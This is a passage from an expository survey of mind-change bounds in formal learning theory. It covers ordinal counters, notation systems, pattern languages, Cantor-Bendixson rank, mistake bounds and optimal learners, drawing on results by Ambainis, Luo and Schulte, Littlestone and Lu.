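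Ambainis, Sanjay Jain and Arun Sharma proved a converse for computable learners. If a machine makes only finitely many mind changes on every possible list, including lists of languages it cannot learn, then a computable counter exists for the class of languages it does learn.

The proof arranges the finite sequences at which the machine changes its mind in a tree, with each sequence below the shorter ones it extends. No branch is infinite, because an infinite branch would be a list on which the machine changed its mind infinitely many times. We can therefore assign ordinals from the ends of the branches upwards, giving each sequence a larger ordinal than any sequence below it. The ordinal at the top is the bound, and each change of mind moves the machine down the tree to a smaller ordinal.

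### Machines that procrastinate

Freivalds and Smith introduced ordinal counters in *On the Role of Procrastination for Machine Learning* (1992). The journal version is *On the Role of Procrastination in Machine Learning* (1993). Their learning machines receive the values f(0), f(1), f(2), … of an unknown computable function f and output programs. A machine succeeds if, from some point on, it always outputs the same program and that program computes f. Replacing one program with another counts as a mind change even if both compute the same function.

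The word "procrastination" fits because a machine may put off setting a limit on how many changes it will make. A machine with a fixed bound must set the limit at the start, but one that starts at ω can wait until its first change, and one that starts at ω·2 can put off setting the final limit a second time.

For example, suppose a machine must learn a function f that has at most f(0) nonzero values after the first value. The machine can read f(0), conjecture that all later values are zero, and correct its program each time a nonzero value appears. If f(0) is 12, it needs at most 12 corrections. Its mind-change bound is ω. No whole number is enough, because f(0) can be any whole number and a demon can force all f(0) corrections.

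Freivalds and Smith showed that a machine that may start from a larger ordinal can learn every class of functions that is learnable from a smaller one, and some classes that are not. Fenner, Gasarch and Postow found a similar hierarchy for a different task in *The Complexity of Learning SUBSEQ(A)*. Their learner is told, string by string, whether each string belongs to a set A, and must find a finite automaton, a very simple kind of program, that recognizes every string obtainable by deleting letters from members of A. Such an automaton always exists, even if no program can decide membership in A itself. Their hierarchy continues through the infinite ordinals up to the first one that is not computable.

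### Names for ordinals

A computer program cannot store an infinite ordinal, only a finite name for it. To use the name as a counter, the program also has to be able to count down from it. A system of notations therefore has to let a program do three things:

- tell whether a name stands for 0, a successor or a limit;
- find a name for the predecessor of any successor;
- generate, for any limit, names for an increasing sequence of ordinals that approaches it.

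In Ambainis's version, a machine may replace a successor ordinal only with its predecessor, and a limit ordinal only with a member of the sequence assigned to it. For ω, the sequence might be 0, 1, 2, …, and for ω² it might be ω, ω·2, ω·3, …. An ordinal that has a name in at least one such notation system is called constructive.

The most familiar system, which Ambainis calls P, has an expression, such as ω³·3 or ω+17, for every ordinal below ε₀. Stephen Kleene's system O has at least one name for every constructive ordinal, and a program can translate the names of any other system into names in O.

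Freivalds and Smith left open whether the choice of system affects what a machine can learn. *The power of procrastination in inductive inference* (Ambainis, 1995) showed that the choice makes no difference below ω² but can from ω² onwards. At ω² itself, there are two systems such that each allows machines to learn a class of functions that the other does not. The 1997 thesis sets out the proofs.

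The functions with a limited number of nonzero values also show how a name can help a machine, if the limit is h(f(0)) instead of f(0). Here h is a function that a program can only approximate from below. For each n, the program produces estimates of h(n) that increase only finitely many times, but it gives no sign of which estimate is the last. A machine that has read f(0) may then be unable to compute how many changes it will need.

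Ambainis constructs a system of ordinal notations that has, for each n, a name for the ordinal ω·(h(n)+1). The name is easy to write down, even if no program can compute which ordinal it stands for. The machine's counter starts at ω² and drops to this name at the first mind change. At later changes it drops by one ω at a time, after the estimates of h confirm that another ω is left. The machine thus gets a bound of the right size without having to compute that size. This method fails below ω², because only finitely many limit ordinals lie below the starting point, and another machine can keep track of them in any system.

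A larger ordinal cannot always compensate for a weak notation system. Ambainis proves that for any system that gives each ordinal at most one name, and any ordinal it names, some class of functions is not learnable from that ordinal in that system but is learnable from ω² in another. Kleene's O is at least as powerful as any other system at every ordinal. For ordinals below ω²+ω·2, machines can learn with every other system whatever they can learn with the familiar system P, but this is not true at ω²+ω·2.

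For a computable learner, a bound of ω² or more is fully specified only if it comes with a system of ordinal notations. Methods that need not be computable do not require such a system, because their counters can use the ordinals themselves.

### Languages built from patterns

Pattern languages are a more natural class with infinite bounds. A pattern is a string of fixed symbols and variables, such as 0x1x. Its language is the set of all strings made by replacing each variable with a nonempty string. The variable x must stand for the same string each time, so 0x1x produces 0010, 0111 and 010110, but not 0011.

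A learner who sees strings from an unknown pattern language can use the first string to limit the possible patterns. No variable stands for an empty string, so the pattern cannot be longer than the string it produced, which leaves finitely many candidates. The learner can then set a finite limit on its mind changes. But the first string can have any length, so no number fixed in advance is enough for all patterns, and the bound is ω.

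For unions of up to n pattern languages, Jain and Sharma proved that the bound is ωⁿ, and Ambainis reports that no smaller ordinal is enough in any system of notations. In outline, the bound rises from ω to ω² when a second pattern is allowed because the first string limits the candidates for only one pattern. Each time the learner revises that pattern, a string that does not fit the revised pattern may appear, and its length then limits the candidates for the second. The number of possible revisions of the first pattern is known after one string, but each of them can bring an arbitrarily large number of revisions of the second.

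Negative data help a great deal. *Ordinal mind change complexity of language identification* (Ambainis, Jain and Sharma, 1999) shows that ω·n is enough for unions of up to n+1 patterns if the learner is also shown which strings do not belong to the language. With a single pattern, the learner needs no mind changes. The first positive string leaves finitely many candidates, and the learner can output "?" until the data have eliminated all but one. With more patterns, it looks for the smallest number of patterns that can explain the data. This number can increase at most n times, and each time only finitely many combinations of patterns remain to be tried.

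The 1999 paper also gives general conditions under which an ordinal bound exists for learning from positive data. One result concerns conservative machines, which change a conjecture only when it fails to include all the data so far. Such a machine has an ordinal bound if the class has finite elasticity, meaning that there is no infinite sequence of numbers in which each new number is missing from some language in the class that contains all the earlier ones. Finite elasticity therefore prevents the data from forcing an endless series of mind changes.

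A simpler condition is finite thickness, which means that each number belongs to only finitely many languages in the class. The sets {i, i+1, …} meet this condition, since 5 belongs to only six of them, and so do the pattern languages. The class of all finite sets does not, because 5 belongs to infinitely many of them. If a program can decide which numbers belong to which languages, finite thickness guarantees an ordinal bound, but the bound may have to be high. For every constructive ordinal, Ambainis describes a class with finite thickness that no machine can learn with that ordinal as the bound.

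Ordinals can also bound mistakes in prediction. In on-line learning, a learner predicts whether each item belongs to the language and then finds out whether it was right. Each wrong prediction counts as one mistake. Jain and Sharma, in *On a Generalized Notion of Mistake Bounds*, proved that the ordinal bounds on these mistakes match the ordinal bounds on mind changes for learners in the limit that receive positive and negative data, always give a conjecture that fits the data, and use only programs that answer yes or no for every item.

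Ambainis, Freivalds and Smith (1999) allowed the counter to run down linearly ordered sets other than the ordinals and found that some of these sets lead to new types of learning. Such a set may even contain infinite descending sequences, as long as no program can generate one. A computable machine learning a computable function could never follow such a sequence, so its mind changes would still have to stop. Sharma, Stephan and Ventsov (1997), in *Generalized Notions of Mind Change Complexity*, had also proposed notions more general than the ordinal count.

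### Counting by position in a list

Some learning theorists measure mind changes without ordinals. They put the possible languages in a numbered list and ask how the number of mind changes depends on the position of the correct one. For each n, they take the largest number of mind changes that a learner makes on any data for the languages at positions 0 to n. Jain and Kinber (2012), in *Mind Change Speed-up for Learning Languages from Positive Data*, trace this measure to Jānis Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds, who used it for learning functions.

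This measure can rank classes very differently from the ordinal count. The class of all finite sets has no ordinal bound, but a method that conjectures the set of numbers seen so far changes its mind at most s times on a set with s members. *Teachers, Learners and Oracles* (2015) uses this class as an example of learning where the number of mind changes is at most a polynomial in the size of the target. The class of sets {i, i+1, …} has an ordinal bound of only ω, but a list of {0, 1, 2, …} may start at 1,000 and work down, or start at a million and do the same. The number of changes on this one set therefore has no maximum, and F(n) is infinite from the set's position onwards.

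For functions, F(n) never has to exceed n. A learner can try the functions in order and move on whenever the data refute one, so it makes at most n changes before it reaches position n. Bārzdiņš and Freivalds reduced this to about log n by letting the learner conjecture programs that are not on the list, and they found a list for which no learner can do much better. If the learner may conjecture only programs on the list, some lists require nearly n changes. These results depend on how one treats repetitions. Ambainis et al. (1997), in *Effects of Kolmogorov Complexity Present in Inductive Inference as Well*, counted only the different functions on the list and obtained upper and lower bounds proportional to n.

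Jain and Kinber show that F(n) can grow far more slowly if a program can tell whether two entries on the list are the same language, and no language on the list contains a different one. Then, for any computable function h that never decreases and has no upper limit, some learner satisfies F(n) ≤ h(n). For example, h could be the logarithm of the logarithm of n, rounded down, or a function that grows much more slowly.

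The learner achieves this by waiting. After k changes, it finds the first position in the list where h exceeds k+1. It adopts a new conjecture only when the data have refuted every other language before that position. If the new conjecture is also wrong, the correct language must be further down the list, where h permits more changes. The wait always ends because no language contains another, so the data eventually refute every wrong candidate. In the meantime, the learner may have to keep a conjecture that the data have already refuted.

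If some languages contain others, the speed-up can fail completely. Jain and Kinber prove this even for lists in which no three languages are nested. For any increasing computable function h, they construct such a list on which one learner needs at most h(n) changes for the language at position n, but every learner needs at least h(n) when n is even. If h(n) = 2ⁿ, the language at position 10 requires 1,024 changes. Trying the languages in order does not help, because positive data never rule out a language that is too large.

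If no language contains another but a program cannot always tell whether two entries are the same language, a multiple of log n mind changes is enough, and some lists require nearly log n. The learner may be unable to tell whether the remaining candidates are different languages or repetitions of one.

Banning conjectures that conflict with the data can also prevent the speed-up. In an example from Jain and Kinber, the learner sees the binary digits of a number, in any order, and has to identify the number. If it may conjecture only numbers that fit the digits seen so far, it needs about log₂ n changes in the worst case. It can achieve this by assuming that every unseen digit is 0 and correcting itself whenever a 1 appears.

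## How the structure of a question sets its bound

Each bound so far has rested on a method that achieves it and a demon argument that rules out anything lower. Learning theorists can also calculate the bound from the question itself, by finding which possibilities finite evidence could single out.

Suppose the engineer knows that her pump will fail at most three times, and she wants to know whether the total will be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Evidence can establish only a total of 3, because no more failures can follow the third, whereas a third can still follow the second. If we remove 3 from the possible totals, two failures establish that the total is 2. If we remove 2 as well, one failure establishes that it is 1. Removing 1 leaves only 0.

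The rank of a possibility is the number of rounds before the one that removes it. The total of 3 has rank 0, and the total of 0 has rank 3. The highest rank, 3, is also the engineer's bound, since she may have to change her answer from 0 to 1, then to 2, then to 3. Removing possibilities with ranks from 0 to n takes n+1 rounds, because the rounds are numbered from 0.

### Isolated points and derived sets

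Georg Cantor introduced this procedure in 1883 for sets of points. A point of a set is isolated if some region around it contains no other point of the set, and otherwise it is an accumulation point. In the set {0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, …}, every point except 0 is isolated. Removing the isolated points leaves only 0, which is then isolated.

Luo and Schulte give a longer example in the plane. The set consists of all points (1/n, 1/m), where n and m are positive whole numbers, the points (1/n, 0) and (0, 1/m) on the axes, and the origin. The first round removes the points off the axes, the second removes those on the axes other than the origin, and the third removes the origin.

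For languages, finite sets of data play the part of regions. A language L is an isolated point of a class 𝓛 if L has a finite subset D that no other language in 𝓛 includes. Someone who has seen all of D then knows that the language is L. The derived sets of 𝓛 are what remains after each stage of removal:

- 𝓛⁽⁰⁾ is 𝓛 itself.
- 𝓛⁽ᵅ⁺¹⁾ is 𝓛⁽ᵅ⁾ without its isolated points.
- If λ is a limit ordinal, 𝓛⁽ᵏ⁾ for k = λ contains the languages that belong to every earlier derived set.

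The accumulation order of a language, also called its Cantor-Bendixson rank, is the largest ordinal α for which the language belongs to 𝓛⁽ᵅ⁾. The accumulation order of the whole class is the smallest ordinal at least as large as the order of every language in it.

The removals must end. If no languages are left, the class is "scattered" and has an accumulation order. Otherwise, the remaining languages form the "perfect kernel". None of them is isolated, so further rounds would remove nothing, and the class has no accumulation order.

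Luo and Schulte credit Kalvis Apsītis with applying Cantor's concept to mind changes in 1994. Apsītis studied the learning of functions and proved that the accumulation order is a lower bound on the mind changes required. Apsītis also used topology to show that raising the permitted bound from α to α+1 makes new classes of functions learnable.

### The theorem of Luo and Schulte

Luo and Schulte extended the idea to languages in a 2005 conference paper, published in a journal in 2006. They proved that some method, not necessarily computable, identifies a class of languages with mind-change bound α if and only if the accumulation order of the class is at most α.

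The proof that the accumulation order is high enough uses a method that gives priority to languages of high order. A language leads if it is consistent with the data so far and every other consistent language has a lower order. The method conjectures the leading language if there is one. Otherwise, it repeats its previous output, which is "?" at the start. Its counter shows the order of its current conjecture, or the order of the whole class while the output is still "?".

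The method converges to the right answer because the true language eventually has a higher order than every other language consistent with the data. Suppose the true language L has order β. It is then isolated in 𝓛⁽ᵝ⁾, so it has a finite subset D that no other language of order β or more includes. Once the data contain all of D, every other language consistent with them has a lower order than L. This remains true as more data arrive, because they never contradict L and can only rule out other languages.

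The counter falls at every mind change. Suppose the method drops L for L′. When the method adopted L, L was leading and L′ was already consistent with the data, since it is consistent with the longer data seen since. L′ therefore has a lower order than L. Before switching to L′, the method may have kept repeating L after the data refuted it, because retreating to "?" would count as a mind change and might come before the data allow the counter to fall.

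A demon argument shows, by induction on β, that no method can have a smaller bound. The claim is that whenever the data are consistent with a language of order β or more, the counter of any reliable method is at least β. This is trivial for β = 0. Suppose the claim holds for all ordinals below β, and let L be a language of order at least β that is consistent with the data.

1. The demon lists members of L until the method conjectures L, as it eventually must.
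2. Take any γ below β. Since L survives the round that removes the isolated points of 𝓛⁽ᵞ⁾, it is not isolated there. So 𝓛⁽ᵞ⁾ contains another language L′ that is consistent with the data so far.
3. The demon lists members of L′ until the method conjectures L′. The method has now changed its mind, so its counter has fallen.
4. L′ has order at least γ, so by assumption the counter is still at least γ. Before it fell, it was therefore above γ.

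Because this holds for every γ below β, the counter was at least β, which proves the claim. Before any data arrive, every language in the class is possible, so the counter must start at or above the order of each one. If the class has a perfect kernel, no ordinal is high enough, because no round removes the languages in the kernel.

Only the demon's half of the proof applies to computable learners without further conditions. No computable learner can guarantee a mind-change bound below the accumulation order, but a program may be unable to compute which language ranks highest.

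### Linear subspaces and conservation laws

A learner sees vectors, one after another, from an unknown linear subspace of an n-dimensional space with rational coordinates, and has to identify the subspace. A linear subspace is a set of vectors that contains every sum and every multiple of its members. In three dimensions, the subspaces are the whole space, the planes and lines through the origin, and the origin alone. The elimination for these subspaces runs as follows.

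| Round | Subspaces removed | Evidence that singles one out | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole space | Three independent vectors | 0 |
| 2 | Planes | Two independent vectors | 1 |
| 3 | Lines | One nonzero vector | 2 |
| 4 | The origin | None needed | 3 |

A plane is not isolated in the first round, since any vectors in the plane also belong to the whole space. Once the whole space is removed, two independent vectors are consistent only with the plane that contains them. In n dimensions, a subspace of dimension d has order n − d, so the origin has order n and the bound is n. A learner achieves this bound by always conjecturing the smallest subspace that contains the vectors seen so far, since every change raises the dimension by at least one.

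This problem occurs in particle physics. Physicists can write a reaction as a vector that lists, for each type of particle, the number produced minus the number consumed. A conservation law assigns each type a number, such as its electric charge, and requires the total to stay the same. Any linear combination of reactions that obey the law also obeys it, so the reactions that a set of laws permits form a linear subspace. Conjecturing the smallest subspace that contains the observed reactions means positing laws that rule out as many unobserved reactions as possible.

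With n known particles, this method needs at most n mind changes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts n at around 200. For the reactions observed so far, the method's predictions agree exactly with the conservation of charge, baryon number, lepton number, muon number and tau number. The order of a conjecture here is its number of independent laws, and each mind change gives up at least one of them. With five laws, new reactions could therefore cause at most five more mind changes.

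### Infinite stages and classes without a bound

The sets {0, 1, 2, …}, {1, 2, 3, …}, {2, 3, 4, …} and so on, which the learner identifies by the smallest number seen so far, require infinitely many rounds. Only the first set contains 0, so the first round removes that set. Of the remaining sets, only {1, 2, 3, …} contains 1, so the second round removes it. The set that starts at i has order i. These orders have no finite upper bound, so the class has order ω, although no single set in it does.

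Adding the empty set gives the class a member of order ω, because the empty set remains after every finite round. The bound is still ω, but a learner may now begin with a real answer, conjecturing the empty set until a number appears. If that number is 5, she changes to {5, 6, 7, …}, and her counter falls from ω to 5.

Larger ordinals arise in the same way. In an earlier example, the technician gave a limit on further failures at the third failure, and the engineer's counter started at ω+2. Once the technician has given a limit of m, the possibility that no more failures occur has order m. The possibility of exactly two failures in total has order ω, because the technician could give any limit at the third failure. The possibility of exactly one has order ω+1, and the possibility of none has order ω+2.

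In the class of all finite sets of numbers, no member is isolated, because whatever finite set a learner has seen, infinitely many finite sets include it. The first round therefore removes nothing, and the whole class is its own perfect kernel. This is why the class has no ordinal bound, even though it is learnable in the limit.

### Reading the order from inclusions

If one language in a class properly includes another, the smaller one has the higher order, because any finite data from the smaller language also fit the larger. The order of a language is therefore at least the length of the longest chain of ever larger languages above it. In *Mind Change Optimal Learning*, Luo (2007) calls this length the inclusion depth and proves that it equals the order in every class with finite thickness. A class has finite thickness if each number belongs to only finitely many of its languages.

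The proof starts with one number from L, which leaves finitely many candidates. For each remaining candidate that does not include L, there is a number that L contains and the candidate lacks. Once one such number has appeared for each of these candidates, only L and languages that include it remain. Working down from the largest languages gives each one an order equal to its depth. The chain above the set {i, i+1, …} consists of the i sets that start at smaller numbers. Subspaces follow the same rule, even though one vector can leave infinitely many candidates, as it does in three-dimensional space, where a vector lies in infinitely many planes.

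Inclusion depth can be too low when a class lacks finite thickness. Suppose all emeralds are green, or else all are green up to some date and blue afterwards. We can represent each possibility as a set of facts such as "emerald 7 is green". None of these sets includes another, so they all have inclusion depth 0. But "all green" has order 1, because the first blue emerald reveals the date of the change, while no finite number of green ones rules out a later change.

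Luo and Schulte also compare accumulation order with finite elasticity, the condition that guarantees conservative machines an ordinal bound. They report that any class with a perfect kernel lacks finite elasticity. But some classes that lack finite elasticity can be learned without a single mind change. Consider the class that contains, for each n, the set of even numbers from 0 to 2n together with the odd number 2n+1. The sequence 0, 2, 4, … shows that this class lacks finite elasticity, because each even number after 0 is missing from some set that contains all the earlier ones. A learner can still avoid changing her mind by waiting for the odd number, which identifies the set.

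### Answers that cover several possibilities

In these problems, each answer names a single language. On many other questions, an answer such as "not all ravens are black" covers several possibilities, and ranking whole answers can then give the wrong bound.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks whole hypotheses in stages. Each stage removes every hypothesis that some finite evidence would leave as the only one remaining. In the raven example, a white raven would leave only "not all ravens are black", so that hypothesis is removed first and gets rank 0. "All ravens are black" is removed next and gets rank 1, which is the correct bound on mind changes. The encyclopedia's theorem matches n mind changes with n stages, but the raven example takes two stages for one mind change, so the number of stages should be n+1.

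Ranking whole answers gives the wrong bound for the question of whether the pump will fail exactly twice. After three failures only "no" is possible, so "no" gets rank 0 and "yes" gets rank 1. This suggests a bound of one mind change, but the demon can force two, from "no" to "yes" and back to "no". The ranking omits the first "no" because it removes that answer as a whole, including the streams with fewer than two failures.

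The remedy is to rank data streams and remove a stream when some finite part of it settles the answer, given the streams that remain. *Guessing, Mind-changing, and the Second Ambiguous Class* carries this out on finite records. It keeps a record at each round only if the record can still continue to a stream with the answer yes and to one with the answer no, both within what the previous rounds left. A yes-or-no question is decidable with fewer than α mind changes exactly when no records remain after α rounds. For "exactly two failures", the rounds are:

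| Round | Streams removed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three or more failures | No |
| 2 | Exactly two failures | Yes |
| 3 | No failures or one | No |

Nothing is left after three rounds, so two mind changes are enough. The nested difference of verifiable hypotheses gives the same bound.

### Why the background assumptions matter

A question can be answerable in the limit and still have no ordinal bound, as the class of finite sets shows. But when the background assumptions allow every data stream, every question that is answerable in the limit has an ordinal bound.

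A reliable method then converges on every stream, so it changes its mind only finitely often on each. If we arrange its mind changes in a tree, as in the argument for computable learners, the tree has no infinite branch, and the ordinal at its top is a bound on the method's mind changes.

For yes-or-no questions, this result is the learning-theoretic counterpart of a theorem about sets. A method can decide a hypothesis in the limit exactly when the hypothesis and its complement are both countable unions of closed sets. Felix Hausdorff proved that every such set is a nested difference of open sets, if the length of the series of open sets may be an infinite ordinal. According to *Iterated Priority Arguments in Descriptive Set Theory* (2022), Kazimierz Kuratowski then extended the theorem to more complicated kinds of sets. Ershov and, for sets of streams, Victor Selivanov proved computable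 versions.

In the infinite version, the open sets grow as their index rises. Whether a stream belongs to the hypothesis depends on whether the first set containing it has an even or odd index, with limit ordinals counted as even. An inquirer can therefore set her counter to the smallest index whose set the evidence entails. More evidence can lower this index but never raise it, and her answer depends only on whether it is even or odd.

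The ordinals involved are always countable, because every round of elimination that changes anything removes at least one finite record, and there are only countably many records. No single countable ordinal is enough for all questions, since each further level of Hausdorff's hierarchy contains new sets.

Now suppose the engineer knows only that the pump will fail finitely many times, and she wants to know whether the total will be even. If she answers according to the number of failures so far, she will be right from the last failure onwards. But her mind changes have no ordinal bound, because any finite record can still lead to an even or an odd total, so the elimination procedure removes nothing. As with the white and black swans, a demon can make any reliable method switch forever, by adding a failure each time the method settles on an answer.

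The tree argument still works if the background assumption is refutable. Every excluded stream then contradicts the assumption at some finite point, so an infinite branch of the tree would have to be an allowed stream. For example, "at most 1,000 failures" is refutable, and it limits the engineer to 1,000 changes. If she assumes only "finitely many failures", which is not refutable, she has no bound. An assumption much weaker than a fixed maximum would be enough to restore one, such as the technician's promise to give a limit at the first failure.

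### Identifying an algebraic structure

In *Calculating the Mind Change Complexity of Learning Algebraic Structures* (2022), Bazhenov, Cipriani and San Mauro applied mind-change bounds to mathematical objects such as graphs and orderings. A learner sees larger and larger finite pieces of a structure and has to say which member of a known family the structure is a copy of. The names of the elements carry no information, since two copies may name them differently. They also studied how limits on the learner's computing power affect the number of mind changes.

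One family of two graphs requires no mind changes. The first graph consists of a triangle and infinitely many isolated points, and the second has a cycle of four points in place of the triangle. The learner outputs "?" until the triangle or the four-point cycle appears.

Two infinite orderings are much harder to tell apart. The first, ordered like 0, 1, 2, …, has a least element but no greatest, and the second, ordered like …, −3, −2, −1, has a greatest element but no least. Bazhenov, Cipriani and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying different criteria for learning algebraic structures*, describe a learner that compares how long the current least and greatest elements have held those positions. It conjectures the first ordering if the least element has held its position longer, and the second if the greatest has. Either the least or the greatest element eventually stops changing, so the learner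 converges.

This family has no ordinal bound, because every finite piece fits both orderings. A demon can add elements at the top until the learner conjectures the first ordering, then add them at the bottom until it conjectures the second, alternating forever. The result is ordered like the integers and belongs to neither type. As with the pump, the learner succeeds only because the background assumptions exclude a possibility that no finite evidence rules out.

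The same issue led to an error in the 2022 paper, which also described mind-change bounds through continuous translations of structures into infinite sequences. Such a translation must give two structures equivalent sequences exactly when they are copies of the same structure. The paper's definition required a translation to produce a sequence for every structure, including those outside the family. Bazhenov and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the 2022 paper, found that two of its results fail under this definition.

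The counterexample uses the triangle and the four-point cycle, and requires a translation to give every copy of the same graph exactly the same sequence. A demon shows the translation only isolated points until it prints something that differs from the sequence for one of the two graphs, as it eventually must. The demon then adds that graph's cycle, so what the translation has already printed is wrong. The results hold if the translation only has to work for members of the family, since it can then wait for a cycle to appear.

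*Syntactic characterization of learnability of structures with mind changes* (Benavente-Fokina and Lempp, 2025) weakens the data as well. In one of its models, each basic fact about the structure may be reported wrongly a finite number of times before the report becomes stable.

### Bounds on wrong predictions

Mistake bounds in on-line learning limit the number of wrong predictions instead of the number of mind changes. In the usual setting, the learner predicts the labels given by an unknown function, which belongs to a known class and labels every input 0 or 1. Inputs arrive one at a time, in any order, and the learner sees the correct label after each prediction.

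The number of prediction errors can differ greatly from the number of mind changes. The ornithologist needs at most one mind change to settle whether all ravens are black. But if every sequence of colors is possible, she may predict the next raven's color wrongly any number of times.

Nick Littlestone found the exact bound on errors in 1988, now called the Littlestone dimension of a class of functions. Its definition uses trees with an input at each fork, one branch for the label 0 and one for the label 1. The dimension is the greatest depth of a full tree in which each path fits some function in the class. If the dimension is d, an adversary can force d errors by working down from the top of a tree of that depth, always giving the label that the learner did not predict.

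A learner can also limit her errors to d. For each input, she compares the functions that would remain after the label 0 with those that would remain after the label 1, and predicts the label whose functions have the larger dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the new input would then give a tree of depth d+1. Every wrong prediction therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining functions, just as every mind change lowers a counter. If the inputs are days and the pump fails on at most k of them, the dimension is k.

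Olivier Bousquet and colleagues extended this argument in 2021 with an ordinal version of the dimension. For example, number the days from 1 and suppose that if the first failing day is day n, at most n days fail in total. The learner predicts a failure only on days she knows to be failing days. If her first error is on day 12, she can make at most 11 more, but there is no finite maximum in advance. The bound on her errors therefore starts at the ordinal ω and drops to a finite number when she makes her first error.

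The adversary does not have to choose a function at the start. Each finite record must fit some function in the class, but that function may change as the record grows. This adversary can defeat a learner who knows only that there are finitely many failures, since every finite record fits some function with finitely many failures. If the function is instead fixed from the start, a learner who predicts failures only on known failing days makes finitely many errors, because each error reveals another of the finitely many failing days.

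*An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (Lu, 2026) determines exactly when a learner can guarantee finitely many errors against a fixed function. This result completes a series of three guarantees, the second of which comes from Lu's 2024 work. OpenAI's GPT models contributed substantially to the theorem and its proof, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the main result.

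| The maximum number of errors may depend on | Classes for which a learner can guarantee it |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the class | Those with finite Littlestone dimension |
| The true function | Countable unions of classes with finite Littlestone dimension |
| The true function and the order of inputs | Those with an ordering of the kind that Lu describes |

The ordering in the last row concerns finite sets of labeled inputs, which Lu calls traces. Only traces that fit some function in the class count. Given a linear order of them, let m(p) be the earliest of all the subsets of a trace p. The order must meet two conditions:

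- If two traces p and q give opposite labels to the same input, then m(p) ≠ m(q).
- For each function in the class, the traces that fit it contain no infinite descending sequence.

Such an order directly defines a learner. After seeing the trace p, she looks at all the traces with the same earliest subset as p. By the first condition, these traces never disagree about a label, so she predicts the labels they give, and 0 where they give none. Suppose she makes an error and her trace grows from p to q. Then the earliest subset m(q) must differ from m(p), because otherwise q would have been among the traces she used and her prediction would have been correct. Since q has all the subsets of p and some new ones, m(q) comes before m(p). By the second condition, this can happen only finitely often.

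For the pump that fails finitely many times, we can order traces by number of failures, with the most first, then by size, with the smallest first, and break any remaining ties by a fixed rule. The earliest subset of a trace then contains exactly the failures in that trace. The learner who follows this order predicts a failure only on the days in that subset.

To prove the converse, Lu takes any successful learner and, for each trace, feeds it only inputs whose labels it would predict wrongly. The resulting histories consist entirely of errors, and comparing traces by these histories gives the required order. The second condition holds because a successful learner cannot make infinitely many errors on one function.

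The guarantee in the third row is strictly weaker than the one in the second. In Lu's example, the inputs are the ordinals below ω₁, the first ordinal with uncountably many predecessors. For each α below ω₁, the class contains the function that labels the ordinals below α with 1 and all others with 0. The learner keeps an ordinal u, which starts at ω₁, and predicts 1 for every input below u. After an error on input ξ, she replaces u with ξ, which is smaller. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the errors must stop, but Lu proves that no learner can guarantee a maximum number of errors that depends only on α.

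This difference disappears when the inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Lu proves that a learner can then guarantee finitely many errors exactly when the functions in the class can also be numbered. The learner predicts with the first function on the list that fits the data, and each error eliminates at least one function that comes before the true one. The position of the true function therefore limits the number of errors, whatever the order of the inputs.

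An ordinal counter has to count down through a single well-ordered scale, whichever possibility is true. Lu's order also has to work for every function in the class, but it rules out infinite descents only among traces that fit the same function. This is why it covers the pump with finitely many failures, for which no ordinal counter exists. However, a learner who follows Lu's order may change her predictions more often than necessary.

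## Methods that make no avoidable mind changes

A learner can meet the best possible bound for a whole question and still change its mind more often than it has to. For example, the best bound is ω when a learner must say which of the sets {0, 1, 2, …}, {1, 2, 3, …} and so on a list of numbers comes from. If the first number is 5, at most five changes are necessary from then on, but a counter that starts at ω may fall to any whole number. After seeing the 5, a learner could therefore switch between {5, 6, …} and {4, 5, …} a hundred times before it began to name the set that starts at the smallest number seen so far, and its bound would still be ω.

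Finite bounds also allow avoidable mind changes. Suppose the engineer knows that her pump will fail at most three times, and she outputs "?" until it has failed twice. She then needs at most one change, because she can answer "two" and switch to "three" if the pump fails again. If she instead answers "three", switches to "two" after a year without a failure, and then sees a third failure, she changes her mind twice, which is still within the overall bound of three.

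### Optimal after any evidence

Luo and Schulte therefore require a learner to do as well as possible on whatever remains of the question after any evidence. Let MC(σ) be the lowest mind-change bound that any method can achieve once the data σ have arrived. By their theorem, MC(σ) is the accumulation order of the languages that are still consistent with σ. A learner is uniformly mind-change optimal if it has a mind-change counter c that meets two conditions:

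- Before any data arrive, c equals the best bound for the whole question.
- Whenever the learner's current conjecture is consistent with the data σ, c(σ) = MC(σ).

The second condition makes an exception for refuted conjectures. A learner may keep a refuted conjecture until it has a good replacement, and it then needs one more change than a learner that had output "?" all along. Luo later removed the exception and required c(σ) = MC(σ) after all data.

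A learner is order-driven if, once it makes a conjecture consistent with the data, it keeps that conjecture at least until the accumulation order of the remaining languages falls. Luo and Schulte prove that every uniformly optimal learner is order-driven. Suppose the remaining languages have order β and the learner's conjecture is consistent with the data, so its counter stands at β. If the learner changes its mind while the order is still β, its counter must fall below β. But the remaining languages still require a bound of β, so the counter is now too low.

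Conversely, a reliable order-driven learner is uniformly optimal if every conjecture it changes to is consistent with the data. We can prove this by setting its counter to the current order whenever its conjecture is consistent with the data, and leaving the counter unchanged otherwise. The learner changes its mind only after the order has fallen, so the counter falls at every change.

Optimality also restricts what the learner may conjecture. If some remaining language has the same order as the remaining class, the learner may conjecture a language only if it is the only one with that order. After the number 5 appears, for example, {5, 6, …} has a higher order than any other remaining set, so the learner must conjecture it or wait. Before the first number appears, the class has order ω but no set in it does, so the learner may begin with any guess. The counter's first fall, from ω to a whole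 number, allows for correcting that guess.

### Angluin's learner for patterns

Dana Angluin published an algorithm in 1980 for patterns with one variable, which may occur several times. The pattern 1x produces every string that starts with 1 and has at least one more symbol, x0 produces every string that ends in 0 and has at least one symbol before it, and x produces every nonempty string. Angluin's algorithm looks for patterns that fit the strings seen so far as tightly as possible. A pattern does this if it produces all of those strings and its language does not strictly contain the language of another one-variable pattern that also produces them. If several patterns qualify, the algorithm picks one of the longest.

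Luo and Schulte show that a learner who uses this algorithm is not uniformly optimal. Suppose the true pattern is x and the first strings are 10, 00 and 11.

| Strings so far | Patterns that fit | Order | Angluin's learner | Optimal learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1x, x0, x | 1 | 1x | ? |
| 10, 00 | x0, x | 1 | x0 | x0 |
| 10, 00, 11 | x | 0 | x | x |

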